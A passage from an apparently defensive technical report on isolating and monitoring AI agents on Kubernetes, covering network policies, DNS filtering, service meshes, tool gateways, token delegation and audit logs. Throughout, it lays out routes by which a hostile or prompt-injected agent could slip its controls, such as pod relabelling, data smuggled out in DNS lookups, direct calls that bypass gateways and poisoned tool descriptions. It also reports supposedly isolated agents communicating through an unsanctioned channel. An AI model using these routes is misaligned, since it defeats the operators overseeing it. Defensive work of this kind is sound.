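Even with a plug-in that supports network policy, some traffic isn't controlled. Policies are only guaranteed to cover TCP, UDP and SCTP, and plug-ins may treat other protocols differently, such as the one `ping` uses. A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node, so services on the node need their own authentication. Most plug-ins also ignore a pod's labels if it uses the host's network. This is one reason to forbid host networking at admission, as Agent Sandbox's example policy does. Another reason, which the project gives, is that host networking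 can expose the cloud's metadata server, from which a machine gets its settings and often its credentials.

### What new processes and new pods inherit

All processes in a pod share its network access. A tool server that an agent writes and starts inside its own pod can reach exactly what the agent can reach, so the pod's existing network policy also covers undeclared tools and sub-agents. But the policy can't give them different access. If one sub-agent needs the public internet, its parent and every script in the pod get access too. Podala Narasimha's design avoids this by running the agent that reads untrusted material and the agent that plans actions in separate pods, with different network rules and tools.

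Network policies select pods by label, so whoever sets a pod's labels affects what it can reach. Suppose a namespace denies all traffic by default, but has policies that let pods labelled `role: agent` reach the gateway and pods labelled `role: downloader` reach the internet. An agent with permission to create pods can give a child pod internet access by labelling it `role: downloader`. An agent with permission to edit an existing pod's labels can do the same to that pod. A pod whose labels match neither of the allow policies gets no access, because the default-deny policy still applies.

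A broker that creates pods from templates avoids most of this problem because it sets the labels itself. With Agent Sandbox, claims may add their own labels under certain domains, so operators should avoid network policies that select labels under those domains. If agents create pods directly, the operator must either enforce the labels with an admission rule or give every pod in the namespace the same access and put `downloader` pods in another namespace.

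A new pod can also start before its network policy takes effect. Kubernetes requires plug-ins to apply a policy from the moment a pod starts, but only if the plug-in has finished processing that policy. This can happen when a controller creates a namespace, a policy and an agent's pod in quick succession, as it might when giving each tree its own namespace. The API server can't report when a policy is ready, but a trusted init container could delay the agent by retrying a connection that the policy forbids until it fails.

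Amazon's plug-in for EKS is weaker by default. AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies* explains that in the plug-in's standard mode, a new pod can send and receive any traffic until the plug-in has configured the pod's rules. A hostile script could send out a file in that time. Setting `NETWORK_POLICY_ENFORCING_MODE` to `strict` makes pods start with all traffic blocked, but operators then need a policy for every destination inside the cluster, including DNS.

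The same plug-in has a more serious gap for clusters where agents create pods. According to AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies*, standalone pods, which have no owner recorded on them, can't have network policies. If an agent created a standalone pod, that pod would have no network restrictions, whatever its labels. The page describes policies as applying only to pods that belong to a Deployment. Pods from Jobs and Agent Sandbox do have owners, but operators should test on EKS whether policies apply to them.

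Changing a network policy is an unreliable way to stop a transfer that has already begun, because the effect on existing connections depends on the network plug-in. An emergency network quarantine may fail to cut existing connections for the same reason.

### Cluster-wide policies

An agent that can create NetworkPolicy objects in its own namespace can allow itself any traffic, and standard NetworkPolicy has no deny rule that the operator could use to block it. The operator should use RBAC to withhold that permission. A cluster-wide policy protects against mistakes in those permissions, because accounts with only namespace-level permissions can't edit it.

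The Kubernetes project is developing ClusterNetworkPolicy for this purpose, and merged two earlier policy types into it in 2025. According to Kubernetes' *API Object Overview*, the plug-in checks the administrator's `Admin` rules first, then ordinary NetworkPolicies, then the administrator's `Baseline` rules. An `Admin` rule can deny traffic, accept it, or pass the decision to the namespace's own policies. `Baseline` rules are defaults that a namespace can override.

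An administrator could write an `Admin` rule that denies egress from every agent namespace to the metadata server and the API server. If the rule selects namespaces instead of pods, an agent can't avoid it by relabelling a pod. The agent also can't override the rule by creating a NetworkPolicy.

Accepting traffic in an `Admin` rule needs more care because it ends the evaluation before namespace policies are checked. The Kubernetes overview suggests accepting traffic to the cluster's DNS server so that developers don't block it by accident. If that rule covered the whole cluster, it would restore DNS to sandboxes whose own policies deliberately leave it out. AWS says that an `Allow` rule in its version ends evaluation, but also that namespace policies can further restrict the allowed traffic. A test with one sandbox would show which is correct.

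ClusterNetworkPolicy was still in alpha in June, when Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, listed Calico, Kube-OVN and a reference implementation as supporting it. The approximate target for beta was KubeCon North America 2026. Cilium, a widely used network plug-in, has its own equivalent, CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy. On Google's Kubernetes service, these policies override conflicting namespace-level policies, according to Google Cloud's *Control cluster-wide communication using network policies*.

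### From a hostname to a permitted address

A standard NetworkPolicy can't specify a destination by hostname, such as `api.example.com`. The operator would have to list the service's IP addresses, which may change without notice. Cilium can allow traffic by hostname by watching DNS lookups.

Suppose a policy lets an agent connect to `api.example.com` on port 443. The agent's program first queries the cluster's DNS server for the address. A Cilium proxy on the node intercepts the query and checks the name against a separate list of permitted lookups. If the name isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the query. Otherwise it forwards the query and receives an address, say 203.0.113.20. Cilium records that this address belongs to `api.example.com` and adds it to the addresses the agent may use, then returns it to the agent. The agent can then connect to 203.0.113.20 on port 443.

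The lookup rule and the connection rule are independent. In an example from Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*, a pod may look up all names directly under `cilium.io` but connect to only a few of them. An agent gains little by skipping the lookup, because Cilium blocks connections to any address it hasn't recorded for a permitted name.

Cilium enforces hostname rules by checking the destination's IP address when the agent connects. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* states that hostname rules share all the limitations of address rules. If a hosting company serves thousands of websites from 203.0.113.20, permission to reach one may allow connections to the others. The operator can reduce this risk by also checking the name the client gives when it sets up an encrypted connection, or by sending the traffic through a proxy that reads each request.

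Cilium also permits addresses it learned from other pods' lookups of the same name, so the DNS server's answers affect every agent with that rule. The Cilium project strongly recommends intercepting lookups only to the cluster's own DNS server, because an untrusted server could influence which addresses Cilium associates with a permitted name. By default, Cilium keeps up to 50 addresses per hostname for each pod and drops the oldest unused ones first, which may matter for very large services.

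### One model endpoint and open DNS

Podala Narasimha's sample Cilium policy allows agent pods to reach only the cluster's DNS server, the agent gateway on port 8080, and one Amazon model endpoint on port 443. The paper describes these pods as having no route to the internet except the model endpoint. That is true of direct connections, so an agent that tried to connect directly to an attacker's server would fail.

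However, the policy permits DNS lookups for `*`, which matches every name. If the cluster's DNS server doesn't have the answer, it normally forwards the query to servers outside the cluster, including the domain owner's. A hostile agent could therefore send out information by putting it in the names it looks up, even though Cilium would block any connection to the resulting address.

The fix is to list the permitted names, which for these agents would be only the model endpoint and the gateway. Exact names are safer than wildcards, because a wildcard again lets the agent choose part of the name.

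A short list of allowed names can break legitimate programs. Pods often look up a name with an internal ending, such as `svc.cluster.local`, before looking up the name itself. If the internal version isn't on the list, Cilium refuses the lookup, and programs in some common images, such as those based on Alpine Linux, then stop without trying the real name. Operators can configure Cilium to respond that the internal name doesn't exist, so that these programs continue to the real name, or configure the pod to skip internal names.

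Even with DNS restricted, data can still leave through the permitted services. The agent has to send the model its context, which may contain customer records or log data, and the paper lists this as a remaining risk. A hostname rule also identifies a service, not an account, so if many customers use the service under one hostname, the rule can't distinguish the operator's account from an attacker's. The same problem applies to any permitted service that stores what an agent sends it, such as a code host.

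Limiting what the agent can read reduces all these risks. In Podala Narasimha's design, tool servers hold the passwords and keys and never return them to the agent, so the agent has none to leak. The design also usually blocks outside access from the sandboxes that run generated code. When a task needs the internet, a person must first approve the access, and the traffic then goes through a proxy that inspects it. The open DNS lookup rule therefore matters more for the agents than for the code they write, unless the sandboxes' policy also permits DNS.

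### Hostname rules at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where hostname rules work | Machines in Auto Mode | Clusters that use Cilium networking and a paid add-on | Clusters that use Dataplane V2, once the operator enables the feature |
| A limit to plan for | Other machines need Cilium or a proxy | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second | 50 addresses per hostname |
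| Cluster-wide rules | AWS's ClusterNetworkPolicy | Cilium's cluster-wide policy | Cilium's cluster-wide policy |

Amazon's own plug-in can filter by hostname only in EKS Auto Mode, in which AWS manages the cluster's machines. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced these hostname rules, along with cluster-wide policies that work with every EKS launch type. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 comparison says that the plug-in can't filter by hostname, which is right for machines outside Auto Mode but leaves out Auto Mode itself.

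The sample policy would also need changes on Microsoft's service. The service doesn't support `*` as a pattern for lookups, so operators have to write narrower patterns, which also removes the paper's open-DNS problem. Its hostname rules don't support Kubernetes service names or a DNS cache on each node, so operators should check that agents can still find the gateway. However, lookups continue and the rules stay in force if the main Cilium program on a node stops, according to Microsoft's documentation.

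The paper's setup on Google's service uses two policies. An FQDNNetworkPolicy, Google Cloud's resource for hostname rules, permits the model endpoint, and an ordinary NetworkPolicy permits DNS and the gateway. An ordinary policy can't filter the names a pod looks up, so an operator who copies this setup needs another way to restrict DNS.

All three providers offer private connections to their model services, so a policy can permit a private address instead of a public one. Google also sells VPC Service Controls, which Podala Narasimha describes as a perimeter that limits where data can go even if someone has valid credentials. This addresses the problem of an attacker receiving data through their own account on a permitted service, at least for Google's services.

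### Agent Sandbox's default policy

Early versions of Agent Sandbox created no network policy unless the template included one, so sandboxes had whatever access the cluster allowed by default. Current versions generate one NetworkPolicy object per template by default, and all sandboxes created from that template share it.

If the template has no rules of its own, the policy accepts incoming traffic only from the Sandbox Router. It permits outgoing traffic to the public internet but blocks private address ranges and the metadata server. This protects the cluster from the agent but does very little to stop the agent from sending data out. An administrator worried about leaks should write an egress list into the template. An empty list blocks all outgoing traffic.

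Blocking private addresses also blocks the cluster's DNS server, which normally has a private address, so sandboxes under the default policy need a public DNS server in their pod settings. This usefully prevents them from looking up names inside the cluster, but their lookups also bypass any filtering on the cluster's DNS server.

Two sandboxes from the same template can't connect directly under the default policy. The sender's rules normally block the other pod's private address, and the receiver accepts traffic only from the router. The router could still relay traffic between them if it has a public address and doesn't check who is calling.

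Kubernetes' example for Microsoft's AKS replaces the default network policy with custom rules. These rules still allow incoming traffic only from pods labelled `app: sandbox-router`, so sandboxes can't connect to each other. But anyone who can create a pod with that label in the same namespace can connect to all the sandboxes.

The example's outgoing rules are too broad to support the accompanying text's claim that sandboxes can't reach the API server or other services in the cluster. The rule for the model provider allows port 443 without specifying a destination, so it allows that port at every address, and API servers commonly use it. The DNS rule doesn't specify a destination either. An administrator who copies the example should add the DNS server's labels and an address range for the model provider, or use hostname rules.

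To write rules based on hostnames, the administrator can set the template's `networkPolicyManagement` field to `Unmanaged` and write a Cilium policy. The controller then creates no policy, so the Cilium policy has to exist before the first sandbox starts. Sandboxes that users write directly also get no generated policy. For these, Kubernetes' *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* shows how to define a new object type that creates a Sandbox and its NetworkPolicy together, although the policy is optional in that example.

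### Hawk, METR's system for testing agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs agents on a Kubernetes system called Hawk. A trusted program called the runner contains the agent loop and makes all calls to the model. The agent's commands run in a separate sandbox, which holds neither a model key nor the model gateway's address. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox can by default reach only the cluster's DNS server and the other pods of its own test sample.

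With this arrangement, the sandbox's network policy doesn't have to allow traffic to the model endpoint, as the policy for Podala Narasimha's agent pods must. The runner normally sends commands and files to the sandbox through the Kubernetes API, which network policies on the sandbox don't affect, so the agent can work in a sandbox that has no network access. However, the runner has open internet access and can run commands in the sandboxes, so code that an agent writes must never run in the runner itself.

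A cluster-wide Cilium policy adds a second layer. It selects sandbox pods by their namespace's label, regardless of the pods' own labels, and blocks their access to the cluster's internal networks and the services that issue cloud credentials. Separate rules keep each sample's pods from connecting to another sample's. METR warns that these rules apply to the pod sending traffic and that the shared namespace is not a boundary, so a pod without the rules could presumably connect to a sandbox.

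Separating agents from each other can matter as much as keeping them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Agents without internet access may still be able to exchange messages through any internal service that more than one of them can write to and read from.

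Some of METR's tests need access to particular websites. At Hawk's `strict` level, the person who sets up the evaluation lists the permitted hosts, and a task can't add others. On most deployments, requests then go through a proxy outside the sandbox. For ordinary permitted hosts, the proxy accepts only requests that fetch something and send almost no data. An agent can copy a repository from GitHub but can't push changes to it. The proxy can also add a password to approved requests, so the sandbox never holds the password.

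Hawk's Kata sandboxes handle DNS differently from the Cilium example. In the most restricted mode, the virtual machine has no network card, and the node answers lookups with placeholder addresses. A proxy on the node connects to the real host if the host's name is on the allowlist. Code in the sandbox never receives a real address, and it can't loosen the rules because the node enforces them outside the virtual machine.

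None of this stops an agent from sending data to a permitted host. METR gives the example of an upload to a package index, and acknowledges that even a request to fetch a page can carry data in its path or headers. Hawk also doesn't yet test a sandbox's isolation before a run, so METR tells users to check that the generated rules permit only the intended hosts before a sensitive evaluation.

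## Service meshes and gateways between agents and tools

A network policy can let an agent's pod connect to a tool server, but it can't control what the agent asks the server to do. It also identifies the agent only by its pod's labels or address. A service mesh, a layer of proxies between services, can check a caller's identity cryptographically. An agent gateway is a proxy that parses agent protocols, so it can also inspect tool calls and block individual ones.

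### What a mesh adds to address rules

Meshes commonly identify programs with SPIFFE, a standard for writing an identity as a short address. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a two-week trial of agents on Kagenti, an experimental platform the company is developing. One agent's identity was `spiffe://localtest.me/ns/beeai-team/sa/beeai-coordinator`, which contains a trust domain (a group of programs that rely on the same certificate issuer), a namespace and a ServiceAccount. A server issued a short-lived certificate for that identity, and a helper program in the pod renewed it.

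When one pod connects to another, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides also encrypt the connection. A proxy then compares the caller's identity with rules on who may call whom. In the trial, agents in the `beeai-team` namespace could receive calls from each other and from the platform's own namespaces. When a test program in another namespace tried to connect, the proxy reset the connection before the program could send a request.

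An agent can't bypass identity rules by copying a label. But if a mesh bases identities on ServiceAccounts, an agent that can create pods can get another account's certificate by running a child pod under that account. The mesh's rules also can't distinguish between processes in one pod or between sandboxes from one warm pool.

Current Kubernetes versions normally give pods ServiceAccount tokens that expire, although Red Hat describes these tokens as long-lived by default. SPIFFE certificates still have the advantages of securing the connection itself and working across clusters.

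### A proxy in each pod or one on each node

Istio, a widely used mesh, originally put a proxy called a sidecar in every pod. Each sidecar uses memory and processor time and slightly delays every request. Sidecars are a poor fit for agents that run for a minute or two, because each new pod has to start its proxy before the agent can make its first call.

Istio's newer ambient mode runs one proxy, called ztunnel, on each node to check identities and encrypt traffic for all the pods there. Rules about HTTP requests need a second kind of shared proxy, called a waypoint, which an operator can deploy for a namespace or for particular services. A tree of 40 agents on four nodes would need 40 proxies in sidecar mode, or four ztunnels and perhaps one waypoint in ambient mode. Ambient mode suits short-lived agents better than sidecars do because the shared proxies are already running when a new agent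 starts.

Kagenti uses ambient mode but still adds two helper containers to every agent's pod. One fetches certificates and the other registers the agent with Keycloak, a login server. Red Hat's claim to avoid sidecar overhead therefore applies only to the traffic proxy.

A sidecar keeps its private key in the agent's own pod, where hostile code that takes over the pod's kernel can read it. A node proxy keeps keys outside the pod, but it holds the keys of every pod on that machine, so an attacker who breaks into it can compromise more agents.

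Red Hat's trial also included a rule that limited callers to HTTP GET and POST requests. The node proxy did not apply the rule because there was no waypoint to enforce it. Operators should test every such rule by sending a request it forbids, since other Istio versions may handle this case differently.

Once an Istio policy allows some traffic to a service, Istio blocks any other traffic to that service that no policy allows. New agents are then blocked by default. However, Kube Agentic Networking's *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking* points out that a mistaken policy on a whole namespace can cut off all its traffic. Kube Agentic Networking is a project of the Kubernetes networking group, which is designing standard rules for tool calls.

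### Closing the paths around the proxy

An agent often finds its gateway through a setting such as a web address, but a hostile agent can ignore that setting and connect directly to the tool server.

In one of Kube Agentic Networking's examples, agents reach a tool server through a path on the gateway, which forwards their calls to the service `server1-svc` on port 9000. A script that connects to the service directly bypasses every rule at the gateway, and nothing in the example blocks such a connection.

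The operator can block direct calls from the agent to tool servers at both ends. A network policy can let the agent's pod reach the gateway but no tool servers, and a mesh rule on each tool server can accept connections only from the gateway's identity. The mesh rule still applies if the network policy contains a mistake. Services behind a waypoint need a similar rule, because a service that accepts connections from anywhere can receive calls that bypass the waypoint.

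A sidecar also needs some protection from the other containers in its pod. Mesh software usually redirects a pod's traffic to the sidecar with network rules inside the pod, and code with network administration rights there could remove those rules. The agent's containers should therefore not have those rights.

None of this covers a tool server that the agent starts in its own container. The two can communicate through standard input and output, without network traffic, so only the sandbox limits what such a tool does. A gateway controls an undeclared tool only when the tool contacts something outside the pod.

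### One tool call through a gateway

Suppose the malicious log line from the earlier example leads an agent to try to scale the `checkout` application to zero. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent sends the gateway an HTTP request whose body contains the MCP method `tools/call`, the tool name `k8s_scale` and the tool's arguments, including `replicas: 0`.

The gateway first identifies the agent by its workload identity and the user by a login token. If an alert started the task, the alert's service identity takes the user's place. The gateway then reads the tool name and arguments from the request body and sends them, along with both identities and session details, to a policy engine. The paper's example uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that evaluates rules written in the Rego language. One rule forbids calling `k8s_scale` with the number of pods set to zero, so the gateway refuses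 the call.

If the agent had asked for three pods instead, the gateway would have held the call until a person approved it, because `checkout` runs in a production namespace. The approval expires, and it covers only that tool with those exact arguments. The gateway checks this with a hash, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless call and then use it for a different one.

After approval, the gateway forwards the call to a tool server, which uses its own credentials to send the change to the API server. The gateway logs the call and the decision under an identifier that links them to the rest of the task. It also limits how often each agent can call each tool.

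The response also passes through the gateway, which can cap its size, remove markup that often hides instructions, and label it as untrusted. Podala Narasimha considers these steps good hygiene but not a reliable defense against prompt injection.

For services outside the cluster, the gateway can add the password or key to the agent's requests, as Hawk's proxy does. Kubernetes' *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026) describes a proposal for outgoing gateways that includes adding credentials for external model services. The agent can't leak a key it never receives, but it can still use the key through the gateway for any request the rules allow. If the gateway adds the same key for every agent, the outside service can't identify which agent made a request, so the gateway's log may be the only record.

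### Why permission for a tool by name is too broad

Like an RBAC permission to scale Deployments, a rule that permits `k8s_scale` by name lets an agent add pods during a busy hour, but also lets it shut the application down by setting the replica count to zero. Most controls between the agent and the tool server don't inspect the requested replica count.

| Control | What it reads | Can it allow three pods and refuse zero? |
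|---|---|---|
| Network policy | Labels, addresses and ports | No |
| Node proxy | The caller's identity, addresses and ports | No |
| Waypoint with ordinary HTTP rules | Also the HTTP method, path and headers | No, because tool calls usually share one method and path |
| Gateway with a list of tool names | The tool's name | No |
| Gateway with rules on arguments | The tool's name and arguments | Yes |

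Rules on arguments need careful writing. Podala Narasimha's rule matches only the number 0, so it would miss a call that gives the argument as the text `"0"`, which some tool servers would convert to a number. In production the call would still need approval. Requiring a number of at least one would be safer, although cutting `checkout` from 50 pods to one could cause nearly as much damage. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

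The sample also blocks all scaling outside production because no rule permits it, although the paper's table lets agents make changes freely in development. Anyone who copies the sample has to add the missing rule.

Argument rules don't work for some tools. If a tool such as `run_python` takes a program as its argument, the gateway can read the program but can't in general predict what it will do. The rules then have to apply to whatever the program contacts, and the sandbox has to contain everything else the program does.

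### How a user's authority reaches a sub-agent

An agent that serves several users often has more rights than any one of them, and a user could exploit those extra rights. Podala Narasimha's design addresses this with OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard for swapping one login token for another. The gateway swaps the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent, and a tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take.

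If *U* is the set of actions the user may take and *A* the set the agent may take, the result is *U* ∩ *A*, the actions in both sets. The paper describes the exchange for only one step, from a user to an agent. If the agent starts a sub-agent with rights *B*, there are two ways to continue:

- The new token can identify the user and the sub-agent, which permits *U* ∩ *B*.
- It can also carry the first agent's limits, which permits *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *B*.

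Suppose the user may read logs and scale applications, the first agent may only read logs, and the sub-agent may do both. Under the first method, the sub-agent can scale applications, so the first agent has gained that ability by delegating. Under the second method, the sub-agent can only read logs. The OAuth standard permits a token to list earlier agents in the chain, but only for information. A service bases its decision on the user and the current agent, so to produce the second result, the login server has to issue a narrower token at each step.

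Operators don't always want strict reduction of rights. In many systems, including KubeIntellect, a supervising agent with few rights passes work to specialists with more. The operator can then hold each specialist to the user's rights and write explicit rules about which agents may call it.

Operators should assume that sub-agents don't automatically get fewer rights than the agents that created them. Kagenti registers each agent with Keycloak so that the agent can obtain short-lived tokens with limited scope, but Red Hat's trial tested which namespaces could connect, not whether rights shrank along a chain of agents. Agentgateway, the open-source gateway in Podala Narasimha's design, can use the contents of a user's token in its authorisation rules, according to its *Release notes*. An operator could use such rules to enforce a reduction in rights that the login server has already written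 into the token.

A hostile parent that requests its sub-agent's token can defeat any of these schemes by giving the sub-agent its own token instead. The trusted program that starts the sub-agent should therefore request the token. This doesn't help when a sub-agent runs in its parent's container and shares its credentials, because the gateway can't treat the two differently.

### The networking group's XBackend and XAccessPolicy

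Kube Agentic Networking's *Introduction* describes two new types of Kubernetes object. An XBackend represents a tool server, either inside the cluster or at an outside hostname. An XAccessPolicy defines who may call which of that server's tools. Both work with Gateway API, the standard set of Kubernetes objects for configuring proxies. The X prefix marks them as experimental.

In the project's main example, the ServiceAccount `sa1` may call the tools `add` and `subtract` on one server, while `sa2` may call only `subtract`. Any agent may open a session and list the tools, but the gateway refuses a tool call unless a policy allows it.

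The designers considered using Kubernetes RBAC for this, with tool names in place of operations such as `get` and `delete`. But RBAC only controls access to the API server, so a proxy would still have to intercept every tool call and check it against the RBAC rules.

An XAccessPolicy can authorize requests in three ways. It can list the permitted MCP methods and tool names inline. It can evaluate an expression in CEL, the language that admission policies use, to test a pattern, such as whether a tool's name starts with `read_`. It can also pass the decision to an external program, which receives the caller's identity and the tool's arguments.

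Kube Agentic Networking's *External Authorization Quickstart* demonstrates the first and third. On a local tool server, an inline rule lets an agent call `get-sum` but not `echo`. On a remote server that answers questions about GitHub repositories, an external program called Authorino reads the `repoName` argument and permits only two repositories, so a question about `kubernetes-sigs/gateway-api` goes through but one about `kubernetes/kubernetes` doesn't. If the gateway can't reach Authorino, it refuses the call.

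The gateway returns these refusals as successful HTTP responses with an error in the body, a temporary workaround for problems in MCP software. A monitor that counts only HTTP errors would miss an agent that keeps trying forbidden tools.

Kube Agentic Networking's *API Reference* contains several details that could surprise an administrator:

- **Empty lists.** In the older version of the policy, a rule with no tool names denies every tool. In the current version, leaving out the names permits every tool, and leaving out the caller permits every caller. The cluster still accepts both versions.
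- **Several policies.** RBAC rules and network policies add to each other, but here every policy on a server must allow the call. If one policy allows only `sa1` and another allows only `sa2`, neither account can call anything.
- **Ten rules.** A policy can have at most ten rules, and each rule can name one identity. Adding a second policy doesn't help, because both would have to agree. If every agent in the 40-agent tree had its own ServiceAccount, the administrator couldn't list them all for one server and would need an expression, an external program or shared accounts.
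- **Short names.** A tool name in a rule can have at most 20 characters. `read_wiki_structure` fits with one to spare, but `kubernetes_scale_deployment` doesn't.

Rules about MCP resources, the data a server offers for reading, have a more serious flaw. MCP identifies a resource by its `uri` field, but the prototype checks the `name` field. A hostile agent could presumably add a permitted name to a request for a different resource, and the gateway would let the request through.

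### How mature the tools are

Kube Agentic Networking warns against using its policies in production. Its proposals are still provisional, which it defines as agreement on the goals but not yet on the details. CEL expressions work in the prototype, but rules that identify a user by a login token do not. For now, an external program has to check the token, which it can read from the request's headers.

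Rules are also only partly portable between proxies. Kube Agentic Networking's *Dynamic Auth* explains that each proxy defines its own names for expressions. In Envoy, the proxy that the prototype uses, `request.path` includes anything after a question mark in the address, while in agentgateway it doesn't. A rule that allows every path except `/admin` would therefore refuse a request for `/admin?x=1` under agentgateway but allow it under Envoy. This is a good reason to follow the project's advice to list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden.

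In June, Kubernetes' *Gateway API v1.6* (2026) introduced the wider Gateway API project's own experimental XBackend, which can represent an outside service such as a model provider. Kube Agentic Networking is adopting it. Gateway API's *Backend* warns that an outside hostname may later resolve to an unexpected address, and recommends adding lists of permitted domains. Agents shouldn't have permission to write these objects, because a hostile agent could point an XBackend at a server it controls and send data out through the gateway.

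Operators who need tool rules today can use agentgateway, a released product with its own policy format. According to agentgateway's *Version support*, version 1.5 was released on 27 August 2026 and supports Kubernetes 1.37 and the MCP specification from July. Istio added experimental support for agentgateway in March, according to CNCF's *Istio brings future ready service mesh to the AI era* (2026).

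### Tools that appear while the agent runs

In August 2026, Kube Agentic Networking's documentation listed dynamic tool discovery without enumeration as not implemented. This feature would let a policy cover tools as servers add them, without an administrator naming each one. Until it exists, what happens to a new tool depends on how the administrator wrote the rule.

| Rule for a tool server | What happens when the server adds a tool |
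|---|---|
| A list of tool names | The gateway blocks the tool until somebody adds its name |
| No tool names | The agent can call the tool immediately |
| An expression that permits names starting with `read_` | The agent can call it if the server chose such a name |
| An external program that checks only `repoName` | The agent can call it with a permitted repository |

Only the list is safe against a hostile server, which could name a tool `read_everything` and have it delete files. The fourth rule has a similar weakness because it doesn't check what a tool does. If the server in the quickstart added a tool that changed repositories, Authorino would allow it for the two permitted repositories.

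A list is also slow to update by hand. If a system that writes its own tools, such as KubeIntellect, had to wait for an administrator to edit the policy, it would lose most of the benefit of writing them. A trusted program could instead test each new tool in a sandbox, start it in its own pod and add its name to the policy. The agent itself must not be able to edit the policy.

KubeIntellect's tools run in-process, so a gateway would have received only the requests they sent to other services, not the calls to the tools themselves. For agents like this, the rules on those services matter more than a list of tool names.

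### Changed tool descriptions

A hostile server can put instructions for the model in a tool's description, or add them after an administrator has approved the tool. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, a server approved months earlier adds instructions for agents to read a secret and pass it in one of the tool's parameters.

The design counters this by pinning descriptions. When an administrator approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of its description and parameter list. If the hash later changes, the gateway blocks the server until somebody reviews it. The gateway should compute the hash from the response it is about to pass to the agent, because a hostile server could send a harmless description to a separate checker.

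Pinning doesn't detect a server that changes what a tool does but keeps its description, or one that puts instructions in the tool's results. Every legitimate update also needs a review, and a newly created tool has no approved hash to compare with.

Kube Agentic Networking's prototype lets an agent list all of a server's tools, including those it isn't allowed to call. A malicious description of a forbidden tool can therefore still influence what the agent does with permitted ones. The project describes filtering the list as future work.

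Two servers may also offer tools with the same name, and a hostile server may do this deliberately to attract calls meant for the other. Podala Narasimha would reject such a tool at registration. Kube Agentic Networking's *Allow AccessPolicy to Target Gateway Objects* leaves the problem for a later proposal. Until then, an administrator who wants to list tools by name should attach the policy to one server rather than to a whole gateway.

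### The objection to a separate model for agent traffic

In *Request for new kubernetes-sigs repo for Agentic Networking*, Lieberman (2025) asked the networking group in October 2025 to host the project. Antonio Ojea, another member, supported the work but didn't want Kubernetes to end up with "different networking models", with separate rules for agent traffic and ordinary traffic between services, and network policies whose effect depends on the product. Ojea also thought the name "agentic networking" was too broad and suggested something like `gateway-api-agentic-extension`.

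The sponsors kept the broad name and answered the main objection through the design. Kube Agentic Networking's *API design* describes the project as built on Gateway API, using its gateways and routes. The project is also replacing its own XBackend with Gateway API's general version. In *GEP-4894*, the Gateway API design document for that object, MCP is one optional protocol among several, so a tool server becomes an ordinary destination with an extra setting.

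This answers the objection for routing but not for permissions. XAccessPolicy is still a separate type, and its policies combine differently from network policies. The wider Gateway API project is also working on identity-based rules for calls between services (*GEP-3779*). An administrator may therefore have to understand three kinds of policy to work out whether an agent can call a tool. Tool permissions need some terms of their own because ordinary traffic has no tool names, but the rules for combining policies could be the same.

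The group had a similar argument in June 2025 about whether to set up a working group on AI gateways. In *"AI Gateway" Working Group Proposal* (Utt, 2025), Rob Scott worried that a new group would spread the networking group too thin, and Ojea thought the work belonged inside the Gateway API project. Shane Utt replied that the new group would only write proposals, which existing projects could then adopt. The working group started that September.

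In the same discussion, Sandor Szücs asked that clients put routing information in HTTP headers, because reading the body of every request makes proxies less efficient. A gateway that checks arguments has to read the body anyway. If it takes the tool's name from a header, it also has to confirm that the body contains the same name, because a hostile agent could write a different name in each.

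## Detecting misbehaviour and stopping a tree of agents

A gateway blocks calls that break a rule, but a hostile agent can still do harm through calls the rules allow or through programs that never contact the gateway. An operator therefore needs a record of what the whole agent tree did and a way to stop the entire tree.

### What each log records

The API server records nothing by default, but it can write an audit record for every request, including reads, which admission control doesn't cover. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the administrator writes an ordered list of rules, and the first one that matches a request sets how much the server records. A rule near the top that drops routine reads to save space could also drop an agent's reads of Secrets.

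Yandex Cloud lists four levels of detail for audit logs: nothing, metadata only, metadata with the request body, and metadata with both the request and response bodies. Suppose an agent cuts the `checkout` application from 50 pods to one. A metadata record gives the account, the Deployment and the time, but the new number of pods appears only if the server also records the request body. For Secrets, metadata alone is better, because recording the bodies would copy passwords into the log.

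A gateway log records each tool call, its arguments and whether the call was allowed or refused. Podala Narasimha treats a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign that a prompt injection is under way. He also proposes comparing each agent's API requests with its usual pattern and raising an alert when the agent uses a new operation, enters a new namespace or makes requests at an unusual rate.

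Neither log covers a program that an agent starts in its own container. Two open-source tools, Tetragon and Falco, can detect such programs by monitoring the node's kernel. Isovalent's *Runtime Visibility* describes Tetragon as combining records of processes, system calls, files and network traffic with the names of the Kubernetes pods involved. Falco checks system calls against a set of rules and raises an alert when a call matches a rule, for example when a shell starts in a container that should never run one. Both tools react to kernel events, so they also record very short-lived processes.

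### Joining the logs into one history

Suppose a sub-agent asks a tool server to scale `checkout`. The API server's audit record names the tool server's account, since the tool server made the request. To trace the change back to the first agent in the tree, an investigator needs an identifier that links each record to the next:

1. The API server returns an `Audit-ID` with every response. The tool server logs it beside the gateway's identifier for the tool call.
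2. The gateway's record of that call names the pod that made it.
3. The pod leads to the sub-agent's claim, on which a trusted broker recorded the parent's claim when it created the sub-agent.
4. The investigator follows the parent links up to the first agent, then follows them down again to find every other member of the tree.

For agents that call the API server themselves, the first two steps are unnecessary. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that a token tied to a pod contains the pod's name and UID, and the API server can copy these into the audit record. This makes it possible to tell apart two agents that share a ServiceAccount but run in separate pods.

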